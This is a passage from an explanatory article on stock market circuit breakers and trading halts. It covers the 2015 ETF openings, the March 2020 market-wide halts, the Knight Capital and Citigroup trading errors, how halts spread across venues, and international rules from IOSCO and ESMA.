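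Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the note's summary, gives the staff's evidence for why prices moved so far. Trading volume after the open was several times its usual level, and much of it came from sellers who gave little weight to Friday's prices. The number of shares offered or sought within 19 cents of the best prices was more than 70 per cent lower than usual for the very largest companies and more than 90 per cent lower for exchange-traded products.

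Many shares listed on the NYSE also opened late there, because the exchange partly relied on people to run its openings on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. The shares still traded on other venues, but firms pricing ETFs lacked the opening prices they normally rely on. InvestmentNews attributes the collapse in ETF prices to these late openings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the main ETF tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

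Nadig's *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (2015) described the SEC note as purely factual, with little conjecture and no policy recommendations. That fits the summary better than the claim in The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* that the note blamed trading rules and opening procedures. The clearest criticism of the pauses came from ICI, the trade body for US investment funds. It argued that exchanges had no common procedure for restarting trading in a share after a pause, and that this may have added to the volatility. ICI's members sell ETFs, so it had an interest in blaming something other than the funds, but the SEC's counts are consistent with its complaint. If a fund resumes trading far below the value of its holdings, its price has to rise, and a fast rise can hit the upper band and pause trading again.

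The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2 per cent, short of the 7 per cent threshold. At their lowest point, the shares in the index were worth 8 per cent less than at Friday's close. The index generally used each share's price on its primary exchange, so it used Friday's closing price for any NYSE share that had not yet opened there.

The company that calculates the index responded by switching to prices from all venues. In July 2016 the exchanges also changed the first reference price of the day for securities with no trade in their opening auction, from the midpoint of the opening quotes to the previous close. The SEC noted an exchange analysis showing that most halts had hit such securities. Under the old rule, an ETF that closed at $38 on Friday and was worth $36 on Monday might open with a bid of $20 and an ask of $40, which gave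 a reference price of $30. With the 10 per cent bands that then applied to heavily traded funds in the first fifteen minutes, it could trade only between $27 and $33, and buyers willing to pay a fair price would push it into a pause.

The 10 per cent band was double the normal width for those funds. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) of BlackRock, a large manager of ETFs, wanted the bands to stay the same width all day. On 24 February 2020, just as markets began to fall because of the pandemic, the exchanges stopped doubling the bands at the open.

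### March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in eight trading days in March 2020, always at Level 1. Before that, it had last halted trading in October 1997.

| Day | Halt began | Reopening began | S&P 500 at the close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | –7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | –9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | –12% |
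| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | –5.2% |

The halts mostly worked as intended. Each time, more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The halt on 16 March came one second after the open, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. An index that relied on prices from the primary exchanges would still have been using mostly Friday's prices, and the MWCB Working Group thought the move away from that method after 2015 had probably helped.

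The failures occurred in the futures and options markets linked to the share market. As each fall in share prices approached the threshold for a halt, the NYSE opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators. When CME Group's staff heard of the halt, they stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in the gaps. The options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts had begun. These numbers are small, but a one-minute delay can matter a great deal in a crash as fast as that of May 2010.

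Before each of the three morning halts, the E-mini had fallen 5 per cent overnight, which was CME Group's limit, so it could not trade any lower. Nobody could tell from the futures price whether shares were about to open 6 per cent down or 10 per cent down, when that information would have been most useful. In October 2020 CME Group raised the limit to 7 per cent, to match the share market, and arranged for index futures to restart five minutes before shares.

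Some of the people who reviewed the first halt doubted that a market open for less than five minutes should be stopped. They considered suspending the threshold or raising it until 9:45. They rejected both ideas because the first minutes are often the most volatile of the day, and because traders had by then learned how the existing rule worked. The Working Group's members operated the system they were reviewing or traded under it. The halt times and cancelled trades are on record, but the group's claim that the halts calmed the market is much harder to test.

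### How the thresholds were chosen

The exchanges arrived at the market-wide thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 per cent by revising the old ones whenever those seemed wrong, not by using a formula. They raised the first threshold to 10 per cent after the 1997 halts. When the 2010 crash stopped just short of 10 per cent, they lowered the threshold to 7 per cent, deciding, in the Working Group's words, "in effect, to split the difference".

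The 2010 crash exposed another flaw in the 1998 rule. The Level 1 halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m., and the crash came at about 2:45, so even a fall of 10 per cent would not have stopped trading. The 2012 revision moved the cut-off to 3:25. It also replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, reset the levels daily instead of quarterly, and cut the Level 1 and Level 2 halts to 15 minutes. A Level 2 halt could previously last two hours.

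In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC proposed raising the first threshold from 7 per cent back to 10. It cited evidence from China that selling had sped up as prices approached a 7 per cent threshold there. The Working Group disagreed, mainly because of what happened in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent, then rose again without reaching 7 per cent. On the four halt days it fell further after trading resumed, to lows between 8 and 12.2 per cent, without settling near the 7 or 13 per cent level. Five days in one month are limited evidence of how traders behave near a threshold, but there had been no other such days since the 2012 rule took effect. The group also counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the index had fallen 7 per cent or more from the previous close, so the rule would rarely have interrupted trading.

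The Working Group also considered using the price of the E-mini or SPY as the trigger. Both trade continuously, so neither would have the out-of-date prices that distorted the index in 2015. The group decided against them because a burst of orders can move the price of a single product when the wider market hasn't changed. On 21 December 2020, for example, SPY jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar spike downwards could halt the whole market unnecessarily. An index of 500 prices is much harder to distort, but the group found that only one company calculated it. The company ran three data centres, but no outside body could take over if its calculation failed. It told the group that it intended to set up an independent backup.

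Limit up-limit down has changed little recently. The SEC rejected the exchanges' proposal to put all exchange-traded products except single-stock ones into Tier 1, which would generally have tightened the bands on those in Tier 2 (Federal Register, 2024). The LULD Operating Committee reported no substantive amendments in 2025 and saw no need to adjust the bands. In August 2026 the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary price bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges expect to begin in December.

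## Knight Capital and the layers of stops at firm, exchange and market level

All the halts described so far respond to prices. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software, but most share prices did not move far enough to trigger a halt. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

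### The old code on the eighth server

The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had rewritten part of its order router so its customers could participate. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to whichever venues could fill them.

The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the router once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

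Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some early orders reached the router. An internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

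After the open, 212 customer orders set off the old code. If a customer wanted 300 shares, the server sent out small orders until it had bought 300 and then kept going, because the counter no longer stopped it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. In 45 minutes, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 shares, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

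Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new positions came from.

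Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but orders on those servers then started Power Peg too.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a firm-wide limit of $100 million that blocked orders would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds.

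A group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012). The firm merged with a rival the next year. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### Which halts tripped

Circuit breakers stopped trading in at least six NYSE shares that morning, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings*. They included China Cord Blood, which had risen more than 150 per cent, and CoreLogic, which had fallen more than 11 per cent.

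Limit up-limit down had not yet started, so the single-stock breaker of 2010 was still in force. The SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* explains that this breaker applied only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m., to avoid disrupting the market's open and close. Knight's router started malfunctioning at about 9:30, so the breaker was off for roughly the first third of the episode.

Even after 9:45, most of the affected shares did not move fast enough to trigger the single-stock circuit breaker. *Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) found that the shares in which Knight built up large positions moved by about 4 per cent during the glitch. The SEC found that 37 of the 154 shares moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight did over half the trading, but a 10 per cent move triggered the breaker only if it happened within five minutes.

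The market-wide rule was unlikely to trigger. Knight was buying some shares and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so its effects on an index would have largely cancelled out.

Mary Schapiro of the SEC said that the new breakers and clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had helped to limit the impact, according to a notice by the law firm CMS (2012). That is probably right for other investors, but the rules left Knight with most of its mistaken trades. The NYSE identified irregular trading in 140 shares and cancelled trades in six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. The Daily Maverick adds that the exchange cancelled only trades at least 30 per cent away from the opening price. One of the six shares was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76.

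A price-based halt cannot detect a fault inside one firm. The price moves sharply only if the firm's orders are large compared with everybody else's, and it moves the same way whether the orders are deliberate or mistaken. A firm can ruin itself without moving the price much. If a program buys at the ask and sells at the bid, it loses the spread each time, and at a few thousand trades a minute the losses add up quickly. Catching these losses early requires information about the firm itself, such as how many orders it is sending, whether they match what its customers asked for, and how much it now owns.

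Steady prices also don't mean that nobody else was harmed. Prices and spreads took a day to return to normal, and large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week, according to *Slow Moving Capital and Trade Execution Costs*, another version of the paper by Bogousslavsky and his co-authors.

### Stops closer to the fault

Several rules and tools now work at the level of the firm or the exchange.

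| Layer | Who triggers it | On what measure | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trade checks under SEC Rule 15c3-5 | The broker's own software | Price and size of orders, repeated orders, total exposure | Before the order leaves the broker |
| Exchange risk limits and kill switches | The exchange's software, at limits the firm sets, or the firm itself | Value of orders and trades, order rate, repeated orders | Automatically once orders or trades pass the limit |
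| SEC's systems rule of 2014 | Staff of exchanges and similar bodies | Faults in their own systems | No automatic stop, but a duty to act and report promptly |
| European duty to be able to cancel all orders | The trading firm | The firm's judgement that there is an emergency | At once, after the decision |

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, dates from November 2010 and applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Their controls must block bad orders before they go out, not just report them afterwards. Each broker sets its own thresholds and reviews them at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that the controls comply.

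The rule already applied to Knight when its router failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight ran most of its checks before orders reached the router, which then multiplied the orders. The SEC suggested a simple control that Knight lacked, comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

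Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million the following Monday. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for different reasons.

Letting firms choose their own thresholds makes sense, because a limit that suits a small broker would stop a large one every day. But firms lose profits when a tight limit interrupts legitimate trading on busy days, so they have a reason to set limits loosely, even though they will also bear much of the loss if something goes wrong.

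Exchanges added their own stops later. In March 2014, Nasdaq began offering a free, optional kill switch, described in a notice on GovInfo. A firm sets the maximum exposure it will accept and receives warnings as its trades approach that level. If they exceed it, Nasdaq shuts the firm's connections and cancels its open orders. The firm must explain what happened and how it fixed the problem before it can trade again, according to Compliance Week.

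The NYSE's equivalent includes a daily credit limit that counts both purchases and sales as positive amounts, as an SEC release of April 2020 explains. This would matter a great deal in a case like Knight's, whose long and short positions added up to $6.65 billion but came to only about $350 million when the short positions were subtracted from the long ones. After requests from several firms, the exchange proposed in 2024 to add separate limits for open orders and for completed trades, according to its filing with the SEC. The NYSE's controls also include limits on the rate of orders and on duplicate orders, which come close to measuring what Power Peg did wrong.

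Exchange rules filed with the SEC let a firm decide in advance what happens when it breaches a limit. The exchange can notify the firm, block its new orders, or block them and cancel the existing ones. After a block, the exchange will not accept the firm's orders again without the firm's consent. The firm can also require the consent of its clearing firm, which guarantees its trades.

Exchange controls don't replace a firm's own checks. An exchange can count only the orders it receives, so a faulty router that spreads its orders over a dozen venues might stay under the limit at each one while its total grows. NYSE rule text filed with the SEC states that its controls are not designed to satisfy Rule 15c3-5 and that responsibility stays with the member firm.

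Knight's failure also sped up the SEC's work on a rule for exchange technology, according to *How the Knight Algo-Glitch Might Impact You* (2012). The SEC held a round table on market technology in October 2012, as reported in *SEC Addresses Market Technology After Knight Debacle* (Flanagan, 2012), and adopted the rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, in November 2014. It covers exchanges, clearinghouses, the data processors that distribute prices and halt messages, and the larger alternative trading platforms. They must test their systems, keep backups, correct failures and tell the SEC about them promptly. The rule helps keep the systems used for halts working, but it does not cover an ordinary broker's router, so it would not have applied to the system that failed at Knight.

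European Union rules in force since January 2018 require any firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders on every venue immediately. The UK kept this requirement when it left the EU. A firm still has to decide when to use this kill switch. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm that cuts itself off may still hold billions of dollars of shares it never wanted.

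### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years after Knight, a London trader's mistake tested several of these layers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published findings on the incident.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. A price feed was down that morning, and the order system used –1 as the index price when calculating the total that the trader checked. The total therefore appeared as –58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see.

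The order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could click past. At 8:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Only 18 warnings were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the soft ones without scrolling down. One of them should have shown that the basket's total value was far over its limit, but because of the missing data it said only that the system could not find the value. A final box gave the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

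| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused some orders | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended others after they had started | 242 | $163bn |
| The rest stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries before the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

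The amount sold was about 0.3 per cent of the mistaken basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the whole day to get close to the average price, which gave the trader time to find the mistake. With a faster algorithm, the amount sold would probably have been much larger.

The automatic controls based on Citigroup's own behaviour, which limited the rate of order messages, produced 226 suspensions. The control based on price, which suspended an order once the share had moved a set percentage since the order began, produced only eight. Staff had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, when prices were unusually volatile at the start of the pandemic, and nobody had reviewed it since. US exchanges had made a similar mistake when they left the 1988 market-wide thresholds unchanged while share prices rose.

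The monitoring staff did not stop the orders. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. It was instead calling colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and that team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the mistake after noticing an unexpected position, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders.

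The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but the firm never extended it to London. Knight had a similar gap. One of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when losses passed a limit, but its router did not. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls. It also criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time without following an order through all of them.

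The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. This was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). Within eleven days of the error, Citigroup had added a hard block in London that cancels any basket worth more than $4 billion, the same limit as in New York. It had also cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 per cent.

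## What happens when one exchange halts and others stay open

An exchange that halts trading in a share can do so only on its own systems. Sellers can still send orders to other venues unless a rule stops trading there too, as US rules now do after large price moves. On 6 May 2010, when trading slowed on the NYSE, some sellers went to other venues and may have ended up in markets with hardly any bids. In Europe, however, when a main exchange halts, trading nearly stops on the other venues too, although they remain open.

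### A model with two markets

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gives a well-known theoretical basis for expecting trade to move to another exchange. It models traders who know a halt may come and choose when and where to trade.

The simplest version has one market and produces the magnet effect. Someone with 100,000 shares to sell would normally spread the sales over time to get a better price, but sells sooner if a halt might come before they finish.

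Subrahmanyam then adds a second market. An order moves the price less on the "dominant" market, which is more liquid, than on the smaller "satellite". Suppose, for illustration, that selling 10,000 shares lowers the price by 0.1 per cent on the dominant market and by 0.4 per cent on the satellite. Normally the trader would sell mostly on the dominant market. But if its price is only half a percentage point above the level that triggers a halt, selling 50,000 of the trader's 100,000 shares there could set off the halt and leave the rest unsold. The trader may then do better to accept worse prices on the satellite, where sales don't count towards the trigger. As traders switch, liquidity and price swings increase on the satellite and decrease on the dominant market.

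In this version the halt stops both markets, so traders switch beforehand. Later researchers often cite the model for a different case, in which only the dominant market halts. The same reasoning applies easily, because the satellite is then the only market left, and people who can't wait take their orders there even though it is too thin to absorb them. Subrahmanyam similarly argues in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a later review for the UK government, that if price moves in one market trigger the halt, investors will move their trades to substitute markets and the volatility will move there too.

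The argument has two weak points. Before a halt, arbitrage links the two markets, so heavy selling on the satellite soon lowers the price on the dominant market too, and switching may not avoid the trigger for long. After a halt, the argument holds only if somebody on the satellite is still willing to quote a price.

### Halts in the United States

Some American evidence fits the model. In October 1989, share index futures in Chicago hit their price limits while the NYSE stayed open. A study by Moser, cited in Subrahmanyam's review, found that this lack of coordination caused trading volume in New York to rise substantially. Shares could be priced without the futures market because an index future takes its value from the shares.

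Two studies of NYSE halts disagree about volume. In one, from 1988, Fabozzi and Ma studied off-exchange trading between dealers in shares that the exchange had halted. Volume fell, but prices became more volatile. They found no sign that prices had become irrational or left easy profits for arbitrageurs, and concluded that the halts did not need to be coordinated across markets.

*When a halt is not a halt*, by Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides (2011), studied a sample of delayed openings, mornings when the NYSE held back the start of trading in a share because buy and sell orders were too far out of balance. Other venues could still trade the share. According to the summary in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* by Clapham, Gomber and Panz, trading away from the NYSE rose significantly during these halts, but execution costs and volatility there were extremely high. The trades also helped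 to establish what the share was worth, and they added information to the indicative prices that the NYSE published while it was closed. Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides therefore thought that continued trading might be worthwhile despite its cost to those who traded.

### Halts in Frankfurt

Clapham and colleagues studied the shares in the DAX 30, an index of 30 large German companies, from January 2011 to September 2015. The main market for these shares is Xetra, Deutsche Börse's electronic trading system. When a share's price moves beyond an undisclosed limit, Xetra stops continuous trading for two minutes, plus a random period of up to 30 seconds, and holds an auction. The three largest alternative venues, Chi-X, Turquoise and Bats, had no such halts and only rejected individual orders priced far from the market. Together the four venues handled about 99 per cent of trading in DAX shares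 on public order books.

There were 3,048 interruptions on Xetra. The researchers dropped those that overlapped or fell close to a scheduled auction, along with five that had faulty data, which left 2,337. They compared trading during each interruption with the 15 minutes on either side:

| Average | Before | During | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turnover per minute, Xetra | €0.63m | €0.22m | €0.74m |
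| Turnover per minute, other three venues | €0.32m | €0.04m | €0.35m |
| Xetra's share of turnover | 66% | 79% | 68% |
| Spread on the other three venues | 0.10% | 0.41% | 0.11% |
| Orders waiting near the current price, other three venues | €0.29m | €0.05m | €0.25m |

Turnover on the open venues fell by 86 per cent, more than on the market that had halted. Their volatility fell by 36 per cent and rose again when Xetra restarted. These results are close to the opposite of what the model predicts.

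The likely reason is that market makers on the smaller venues depend on Xetra. A firm that buys shares on Chi-X usually expects to sell them within moments, often on Xetra, and it uses Xetra's price to decide what to bid. During the auction it can do neither, so it widens its spread or leaves, and others have little to trade against. High-frequency traders made 30 to 49 per cent of trades in European markets at the time but only about 3 per cent of those in auctions.

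Clapham and colleagues tested this explanation with a regression. They measured how widely trading was spread across venues as one divided by the sum of the squares of the venues' market shares. A stock that trades on a single venue scores 1, and a stock that trades equally on two venues scores 2. Average market shares give a score of about 2.0 before an interruption and about 1.5 during it. The score fell further for stocks with more high-frequency trading, which supports the explanation, although the researchers estimated that activity from the ratio of orders to trades.

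They also found a larger fall for shares that normally traded on more venues, which they call counter-intuitive. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since a share that starts at 2.5 can fall further than one that starts at 1.5.

A two-minute interruption is also a weak test of the model. Few people need to sell too urgently to wait two minutes, and traders could still use Xetra during the halt, because it was accepting orders and publishing the price at which the auction would settle. The result might be different if Xetra closed for an hour.

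The pattern extends beyond Germany. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) studied 8,896 halts across EU venues between April and December 2016 in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a working paper from the EU's securities regulator. When a share's main market halted, trading in that share dropped drastically on satellite markets, even though they were open. The paper calls this a "hidden" circuit breaker.

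### From one share to others in London

Traders who can't sell one share may sell another instead, so a halt can spread selling to other shares as well as other venues. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018), in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, looked for this on the London Stock Exchange in July and August 2011. The exchange halted trading in a share for at least five minutes when its price moved a set amount, usually 10 per cent, from the last auction price.

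One study compared 169 halts with 135 near-halts, in which a share came within one percentage point of its limit but did not cross it in the next 15 minutes. It matched each halt with the five near-halts closest in date and time of day, then measured trading in the roughly 600 other shares. It excluded the halted share because a near-halted share has, by definition, not moved much further, so it will look calmer than a halted one whether or not halts do any good. To show the problem, the study tested a hypothetical limit of 7 per cent. Shares that crossed it became more volatile than shares that nearly did, although no trading had been halted.

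In the 15 minutes after a halt, volatility in the other shares was about 7 per cent lower than after a near-halt, and spreads were about 1 per cent narrower. The volume traded did not change significantly. The fall in volatility is about a seventh of a standard deviation and only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. Brugler and colleagues describe it as half a standard deviation, but they appear to have divided an effect measured in logarithms by the standard deviation of the original figures instead of that of the logarithms, which they also report.

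Brugler and colleagues found that the halts in London did not push volatility into other shares, and may have reduced it slightly. A study by Cui and Gozluklu of 54 halts under the US single-stock rule of 2010 found that large price moves and heavy trading did spread to other shares. Brugler and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two rules respond to different events. They also warn that their two months of data did not include the most severe market-wide stress, when a halt in one share might well spread the selling.

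### Two outages

An exchange outage is a useful natural experiment because the halt is unrelated to prices and lasts much longer than two minutes.

On 8 July 2015 a technical fault stopped all trading on the NYSE from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m. According to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016), total trading volume in shares of NYSE-listed companies that day was well within the normal range for the first seven months of 2015. The NYSE's share of that volume fell, and other venues, especially other exchanges, had unusually large increases.

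In October 2020 a fault stopped trading for almost three hours at Euronext, which runs the exchanges in Paris, Amsterdam and several other European cities. The shares listed on those exchanges also trade on alternative venues, which stayed open, but trading there largely stopped too.

The American venues could set prices without the NYSE, which explains the difference better than the length of the outages, since both lasted for hours. When the NYSE's quotes disappeared, the merged US price feed still showed traders the best price in the country, and firms were used to pricing a share from several order books at once. Europe had no merged feed of this kind in 2020. Its market makers relied on the main exchange's price, and some alternative platforms matched buyers and sellers at the midpoint of the main exchange's spread, so they had no price at all during the outage.

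Two outages aren't enough to prove that trade moves only when the open market has its own prices, since the markets differed in other ways too, but most of the earlier evidence fits this explanation. Trade moved to the NYSE in 1989 and away from it during the delayed openings, and in both cases the open market had its own prices. In Frankfurt, the alternative venues took their prices from Xetra, and trade stopped.

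US trading venues depend on a share's primary exchange for some prices. When a later fault stopped trading in some NYSE-listed shares, other exchanges kept trading them, but Markets Media, a trade publication, reported that many people were asking how closing prices would be calculated if the NYSE did not recover by 4 p.m. The next day's thresholds for market-wide halts depend on closing prices. According to IEX, a smaller US exchange, most of the work of finding new prices during a market-wide halt also happens on each share's primary exchange.

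### What a uniform halt gains and costs

The case for stopping every venue at once is strongest when venues other than the halted exchange can set their own prices, because trading then moves to them. A uniform halt prevents urgent orders from reaching a thin market and brings buyers and sellers back together in one auction. It also prevents venues that stay open from winning business from those that must halt. Supporters of coordination in Europe make this argument about a level playing field, according to Guillaumie and colleagues.

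A uniform halt doesn't stop people from selling early in anticipation of it. It also removes the information that Chakrabarty and colleagues found in trades on other venues, and the last place to sell for someone who must raise cash immediately. In a theoretical paper summarised by Guillaumie and colleagues, Draus and Van Achter point out that a circuit breaker stops panicking sellers and those who really need the money alike. It does the most good when few traders are likely to need cash urgently. Critics of coordination also say that reopening many venues together is technically difficult, and that one set of limits may not suit every market.

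The useful rule is to halt every venue after an extreme price move but keep competitors open when one exchange has a technical fault. On 8 July 2015, a uniform halt would have turned the NYSE's computer fault into a national closure lasting more than three and a half hours.

Clapham and colleagues conclude that Europe does not need to coordinate its halts because traders already stop by themselves, provided they agree on one dominant market. Xetra's share of DAX trading fell from 69 to 61.5 per cent over the period they studied, and they accept that coordination might become necessary if it fell much further. They also found that the shift towards Xetra was slightly weaker on days when interruptions hit many shares, which are the days when halts matter most.

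When one exchange halts, traders on the others stop by themselves only because they all rely on the same price. A business that loses access to one AI provider can send its work to another without relying on anything like a shared price, so there is less reason to expect it to wait.

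## How halts differ between countries, and efforts to align them

The US rules stop trading in a share on every American venue at once, but they do not apply abroad. Each large share market has its own design, and some only forbid trades outside a daily price range, without stopping trading.

| Place | Trigger | Reference price | How long it lasts | Who sets the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
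| United States, one share | Best price stuck for 15 seconds at a band, usually 5% or 10% away | Average of the past five minutes | 5 minutes, sometimes longer | Exchanges jointly, with SEC approval |
| United States, whole market | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Previous close | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Exchanges jointly, with SEC approval |
| European Union | One share moves beyond the venue's own limit | Usually two, one fixed and one that follows recent trades | Varies; about two minutes on Frankfurt's Xetra | Each venue, which reports to its national regulator |
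| United Kingdom | One share moves too far; usually 10% in London in 2011 | Last auction price | At least 5 minutes | Each venue, under rules inherited from the EU |
| Japan | One share reaches a daily limit in yen that depends on its price | Previous close | Rest of the day, but trading inside the limit continues | Exchange, with the regulator's approval |
| South Korea | KOSPI index is down 8%, 15% or 20% for a minute | Previous close | 20 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Exchange, with the regulator's approval |
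| Mainland China | One share moves 10%, or 20% on the newer technology boards | Previous close | Rest of the day, but trading inside the limit continues | Exchanges, with the regulator's approval |

A daily price limit can keep people from selling for much longer than a halt can. A mainland Chinese share that closed at 100 yuan yesterday can trade at 90 today, but no lower. In a panic, sellers queue at 90 and find no buyers, so trading effectively stops until the next day, when the limit drops to 81. China added a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and abandoned it within days.

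The law behind these rules also differs. In the United States, Japan and China, the law only requires exchanges to run an orderly market, and exchanges developed halts to comply. In the EU and South Korea, the law requires some mechanism against extreme price moves but leaves the method to the exchange. Regulators in Canada, Australia, India and Russia write some of the thresholds or other details themselves. This classification comes from IOSCO's *Mechanisms Used By Trading Venues To Manage Extreme Volatility* (2018), the main attempt to describe and align halts worldwide. IOSCO is the International Organization of Securities Commissions, through which national securities regulators cooperate.

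### What IOSCO recommended

IOSCO surveyed regulators and trading venues in its member countries and made eight non-binding recommendations. It said venues should have automatic mechanisms for extreme price moves, fit them to each type of security and check regularly that they still work. Regulators should decide what information they need for supervision, and venues should keep records and supply details of halts on request. Venues should also explain the mechanisms to traders and tell them promptly when one triggers. The last recommendation covers communication between venues.

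IOSCO left the thresholds, the length of halts and the choice between single-share and market-wide rules to each country. It called a single model for all markets unsuitable, because markets differ in structure and a small company's share price normally swings more than a large one's. It also accepted that a venue with little trading might rely on market makers instead of an automatic mechanism.

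The report also describes two approaches to setting limits. Some venues set wide limits and never change them during a crisis, so that traders know in advance how their orders will be handled. Others set narrow limits and keep the power to loosen them. For example, Canada's regulator widened its single-share limits before the US presidential election of November 2016. On 24 June 2016, after the Brexit vote set off many halts, the Madrid exchange widened one of its limits to 25 per cent for all shares. The second approach makes an automatic halt partly discretionary, because someone has to judge which price moves are normal in the circumstances.

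### Europe's volatility auctions

When a share's price moves sharply, European venues mostly switch that share to an auction for a few minutes, as Xetra does. EU law encourages this by making each exchange responsible for halts in individual securities. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, summarised the duty in *MiFID II* (2017), named after the EU's main law on securities markets. A regulated market must be able to halt or constrain trading when a security's price moves significantly in a short time, on that market or a related one. An American-style market-wide halt would need one index for the whole market and one body to set its threshold, whereas the EU has many national exchanges with their own indices.

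ESMA's *Calibration of circuit breakers and publication of trading halts under MiFID II* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, gives guidelines for setting the limits. Under these guidelines, venues should base limits on statistics about past price swings, with tighter limits for heavily traded securities and wider limits for low-priced securities. Venues may vary the length of a halt at random, provided they announce the minimum and maximum. They should consider how related markets manage volatility but need not copy their methods.

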